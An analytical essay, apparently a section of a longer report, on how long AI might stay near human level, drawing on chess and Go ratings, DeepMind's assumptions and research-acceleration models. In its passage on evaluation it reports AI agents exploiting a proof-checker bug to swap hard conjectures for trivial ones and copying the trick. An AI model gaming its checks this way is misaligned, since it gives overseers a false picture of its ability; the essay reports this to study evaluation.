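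The pace hardly changed when programs passed the best human. By July 2020 the highest rating was 3558, so programs had gained another 656 points in 14 years, or 47 a year. At that rate, a program that has just matched the best player will be 100 points ahead about two years later. If "slightly above human" means a lead of up to 100 points over the best player, chess programs spent half a century within the human range and about two years slightly above it.

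The time this takes also depends on which human is the starting point. An average chess player has a rating of about 1500 and a professional about 2200. A program that gains 43 points a year takes 32 years to get from the average player's level to Carlsen's peak, but only 16 from professional level.

AI Impacts found no transparent sources for the earliest ratings, so the figure of 49 years is rough. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts in 1984, with a program rated 1631, and shows programs passing human level by 2005. If both sets of ratings are right, programs gained about 31 points a year before 1984 and 58 a year from then until 2006, a speedup that a long average would not show.

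*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from the level of human beginners to that of the best players of the board game. Programs were already better than beginners by 1987. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. If rating gaps add up, the later version was better than Ke Jie as long as the May version could win more than 11% of its games against him.

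AI Impacts (2020) has similar estimates for other tasks, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds the television quiz *Jeopardy!*:

| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | above the best human | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner | above the best human | over 30 years |
| Draughts | beginner | above the best human | over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
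| ImageNet (sorting images) | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |
| *Jeopardy!* | lower champion | above the world champion | 2 to 3 years |

The last two rows cover only part of the human range. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range in *Jeopardy!* would have taken at least ten years.

### Why games may mislead

Most of these examples are games, and AI Impacts warns that the pattern may be less common elsewhere. Chess masters spend years practising a single skill, which puts them far ahead of beginners. On tasks where training makes less difference, the human range could be narrower and machines could cross it faster.

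The number of years also depends on how much people invest. For most of those 49 years, chess programmers had far less money and computing power than AI companies have now.

Recent tests suggest a faster crossing of the human range. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, an online analysis of technical and scientific benchmarks, estimates that AI models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own subjects in 2025. It forecasts that models will match top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Moving from average to top performance would then take about five years. The analysis notes that data on human performance are sparse and that benchmarks measure ability imperfectly. Technical and scientific questions are also among the tasks machines do best.

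*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes machines as overtaking people rapidly but unevenly between 2023 and 2026. Machines passed expert scores in graduate-level science, competition mathematics, software benchmarks and structured medical diagnosis. People kept decisive advantages in working reliably over long periods, solving genuinely new problems, knowing what they don't know and learning from few examples.

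They also report that the length of task machines can complete with a 50% success rate doubled roughly every seven months. Suppose this continues, and a machine can now do tasks that take a person an 8-hour working day. A working month is about 170 hours, which is 4.4 doublings more, so the machine would reach month-long tasks in about two and a half years. If the doubling time fell to four months, it would need about a year and a half.

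### Is the human range narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people occupy a narrow band in the range of possible intelligence. On this view, the village idiot and Einstein look far apart to us only because we are human. Human brains are nearly identical to one another compared with the brains of other animals, so getting a machine from the village idiot's level to Einstein's might take little engineering effort, and machines would pass through the human range very quickly.

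AI Impacts replies that people differ a great deal on tasks we care about. In a 1957 study, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. People with similar bodies can also perform very differently. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

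But these differences don't show how hard it is to build a better machine. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, so we would expect people to vary whether or not intelligence is hard to improve. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part will make it better. AI Impacts gives the extreme case of a brain-dead person, whose brain has much the same structure as a healthy person's. That similarity doesn't mean an AI at the brain-dead person's level is nearly at the healthy person's level.

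The similarity of human brains is therefore weak evidence that machines will pass us quickly. The records for chess and Go are better evidence that crossing the range of human ability can take a lot of engineering effort, although they cover only those two games.

### The "no human ceiling" assumption

Machines would stay near human level indefinitely if something stopped their progress there. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, assume that nothing will. Their "no human ceiling" assumption is that AI will not stop advancing at a task once it matches the most capable human. They defend it with three claims:

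- **Machines have already passed everyone at several tasks.** In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, which gives it an expected score of 98.8% against Carlsen at his peak. They also cite Go, *Jeopardy!* and predicting the structure of proteins.
- **AI is becoming more general.** OpenAI's o1, a single system from 2024, reached the 89th percentile in competitive programming, did as well as the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad, and beat people with PhDs on a set of science questions.
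- **There is no known principled reason for progress to stop at human level.** They looked for one and found none, and they call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

The first claim is well established but covers only special cases. Every game of chess has a result, so a program can learn which moves work by playing against itself, without a stronger teacher. Nobody has an equally clear way to score a choice of which scientific problem to spend ten years on. The second claim is stronger now than in 2025, because models have since done much harder mathematics and programming.

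The third claim doesn't rule out progress slowing near human level for practical reasons, such as a shortage of data or money, even if no principle makes that level special.

A common argument concludes that machines should quickly leave us behind, but its premises don't show that this would happen quickly. As *How Smart Are Humans?* summarises the argument before offering a contrary scenario, people are so much more intelligent than animals that the range of possible intelligence must be wide, and it would be surprising if we were at the top. The argument adds that there is no reason to expect progress to slow down at our level. Chess programs didn't slow down at human level, but they had taken 49 years to get there from beginner level.

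### Does learning from people impose a limit?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why language models could surpass people, even though they learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. A model learns from almost all written text, so it can plan with a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. It can use tools and write new ones. Computers can search through far more options than people can, as AlphaGo did. Millions of copies of a model can exchange information much faster than people can speak or write.

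A model that imitates many people can outperform each of them. Suppose that every doctor diagnoses a certain illness correctly 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that there are only two possible diagnoses. The majority verdict of 11 doctors is then right 92% of the time, so a model that learns to predict the most common verdict would be better than any of the doctors it learned from. But if all the doctors learned the same mistake at medical school, the model would learn it too.

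Imitation is also only part of how developers train current systems. According to Genewein and colleagues, later training stages have started to use as much computing power as the original training on text, or more. These stages often reward success on artificial tasks. A model can be rewarded for writing a working program even if no person could have written it.

A harder version of the objection is the "abstraction barrier" proposed by Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper by Genewein and colleagues. Current models are very good at combining concepts that people already have, but they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues consider a model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would reason its way to general relativity without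 calculus or a concept of universal gravitation.

This looks like the kind of principled reason that Shah and colleagues couldn't find a year earlier. If Lerchner is right, rapid gains on benchmarks show only that machines are mastering what people already know, and progress could slow after that. New concepts would have to be tested in experiments, and faster computers don't make chemical reactions run faster.

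Shah and colleagues offer a possible counterexample in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They credit it with an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any human's. AlphaFold learned from data about proteins, not from people's descriptions of how to predict their shapes. This suggests that machines can find useful patterns nobody has put into words, though such patterns may fall well short of a concept like gravity.

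### Four routes past human level

Even if the abstraction barrier kept a single machine near human level, a large group of such machines might exceed it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which face different obstacles.

**More computing power and data.** Developers may run out of high-quality text later this decade, and training models repeatedly on the output of earlier ones can make them worse. Developers might avoid this by letting a model spend longer on a problem, keeping its better answers and training the next model on them. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, improved in a similar way. The supply of chips, electricity and investment would also have to keep growing, and large systems lose time moving data between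 chips.

Current models still can't keep learning reliably from experience, and they struggle to make good decisions in interactive settings. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods need additions even to reach AGI. Researchers may find the new algorithms by improving current systems step by step, or may need a completely different approach. Nobody can forecast when such an approach would arrive, so the need for new algorithms could make the near-human stage very long or very short.

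Many machines could divide up a problem too large for one, as researchers at an institute do. The head of an automated company could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. But coordination gets harder as groups grow, and copies of one model may lack the variety of skills that makes human groups effective.

Machines can improve AI by writing better code for their successors, producing data that later models learn from, and specialising to save resources. Genewein and colleagues illustrate specialisation with Einstein, who couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. But running large experiments and making better chips take time, even if the researchers are machines that think very quickly.

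On every route, developers also need to tell whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Without the objectors, someone who looked only at the number of proofs would have thought the group was getting better at mathematics. Evaluation gets harder above human level, where people can no longer supply the correct answers.

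People could also decide to keep machines near human level. Governments might limit further development after an accident or because of public opposition, although Genewein and colleagues note that economic and military competition would create pressure to continue it.

### Can there be no jumps and still very little time?

If machines could jump from human level to far above it in one step, there might be no near-human stage to analyse. Shah and colleagues exclude this by assuming "approximate continuity", which means that general ability won't make large jumps as long as computing power, data and research effort grow gradually.

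One reason is that a real job usually requires several skills. If a machine suddenly gets much better at one of them, its other skills still limit how well it does the job. Shah and colleagues also cite a search of history for sudden technological progress, which found several cases of more than a century's progress at once but suggested that such cases are rare. Their approach can tolerate sudden improvements only if they are not too large, not too frequent and confined to narrow skills.

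AI models sometimes improve suddenly at particular skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

Some sudden jumps in ability may come from how researchers score tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as a success only if all ten are right. When a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate rises from 11% to 60%. The underlying skill improved steadily, but an employer who needs the whole task done would still notice a large change.

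The continuity assumption is about inputs, not time, and the difference matters for the length of the near-human stage:

gain per year = gain per doubling of inputs × doublings per year.

Suppose each doubling of inputs adds 20 Elo points to a machine's ability, which is an invented figure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. If inputs grew at that rate, they would double about 3.3 times a year, adding 66 points, and a machine would go from parity with humans to a 100-point lead in a year and a half. If automated researchers raised the rate to 33 doublings a year, the same lead would take about eight weeks. Ability would still rise continuously with inputs, but a regulator who needed a year to write new rules would be too late.

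### How much could machines speed up AI research?

How long machines stay near human level depends heavily on whether they speed up the work of building better ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers in the coming years, and expects total AI research capability to keep growing by many orders of magnitude afterwards. Its example starts with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers. At tenfold growth a year, there would be 10 million after two years, even if none of them had become more intelligent.

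More researchers may not be enough, because ideas get harder to find. In the semiconductor industry, research productivity fell eighteenfold over four decades. Genewein and colleagues compare that fall with how quickly a company could add machine researchers. If the number of copies it could run for the same cost grew tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many after about 15 months. If the growth came only from better hardware and software, at fourfold a year, this would take about 25 months. The added copies would make up for the fall in productivity, as long as thinking was the only limit on research.

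Shah and colleagues review attempts to measure the strength of this feedback. They use the ratio r = λ/β, where λ is the payoff from extra research effort and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Ord's model. Fully automated software research speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. A 2024 estimate for computer chess put r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so the data fit a slowdown better but don't exclude an acceleration. For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

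The model behind these estimates leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which biases its growth forecasts upward. It also assumes a fixed supply of hardware, which biases them downward.

More recent achievements show that machines contribute to AI research, but not whether each improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one. In 2026, experiments at Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.8 showed that automated researchers can improve small models on faults that an existing test can score. AI also helps people write research code, tune training runs and design chips. Genewein and colleagues still call the dynamics poorly understood and think that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly.

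### "Normal technology" and slow adoption

AI might also change society slowly even if it reaches human level soon. Genewein and colleagues mention that AGI might be what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology". Its effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies would have time to adapt without large disruptions.

Several economists have also predicted modest effects. Shah and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by William Nordhaus that puts economic growth of 20% a year at least a century away, and a 2024 forecast by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add at most 0.9% to US output over ten years. Other models in the same review allow growth of more than 30% a year by 2045.

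Machines could be far more capable than people and still have small economic effects. A machine could be much better than any doctor at diagnosis while hospitals were still working out who would be liable for its mistakes. For questions about jobs or public institutions, the machines that matter are the ones people use, and these could lag well behind the best ones in laboratories.

Success on benchmarks may also exaggerate what machines can do at work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. It also cited evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, so a low success rate today is weak evidence that machines will stay below human level at such work for long.

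### How long can the gap stay fixed?

The gap between machine and human ability can change, as long as it changes too little to affect the theorist's conclusion. An argument about supervision that holds until the machine is 100 Elo points ahead would last about two years at the pace of computer chess. An argument that fails once machines can handle jobs twice as long would last seven months at the pace that Margondai and colleagues report. If automated research makes progress ten times faster, these periods shrink to about eleven weeks and three weeks.

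Surveyed experts have been very uncertain about how long machines would take to go from human level to superintelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. On those figures, an analysis that assumes superintelligence has not arrived has a 90% chance of being right about that for the first two years, but only a 25% chance for the full thirty. Even without superintelligence, machines could move too far above human level for many arguments to hold. The survey is also old. In a more recent one that Shah and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

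If something like the abstraction barrier makes individual machines plateau, a theorist can treat the gap between one machine and one person as fixed for as long as the barrier lasts. That would be enough to study whether a person can check one machine's contract, but not whether people can compete with all the machines together, because the number of copies could still grow tenfold in a year.

If AI turns out to be a normal technology and employers adopt better machines slowly, studies of employment could reasonably treat the machines in use as near human level for years. The same assumption would be risky in a study of cyberattacks, because an attacker can use the best available machine immediately.

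Shah and colleagues plan for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, rather than for a set number of years, and leave superintelligence to later research. They expect to test their methods again as machines improve, and to use AI to speed up the safety work if progress accelerates. With this approach, the gap between machines and human level has to stay small only until the next round of tests, but people have to finish each round before the machines become too capable for it.
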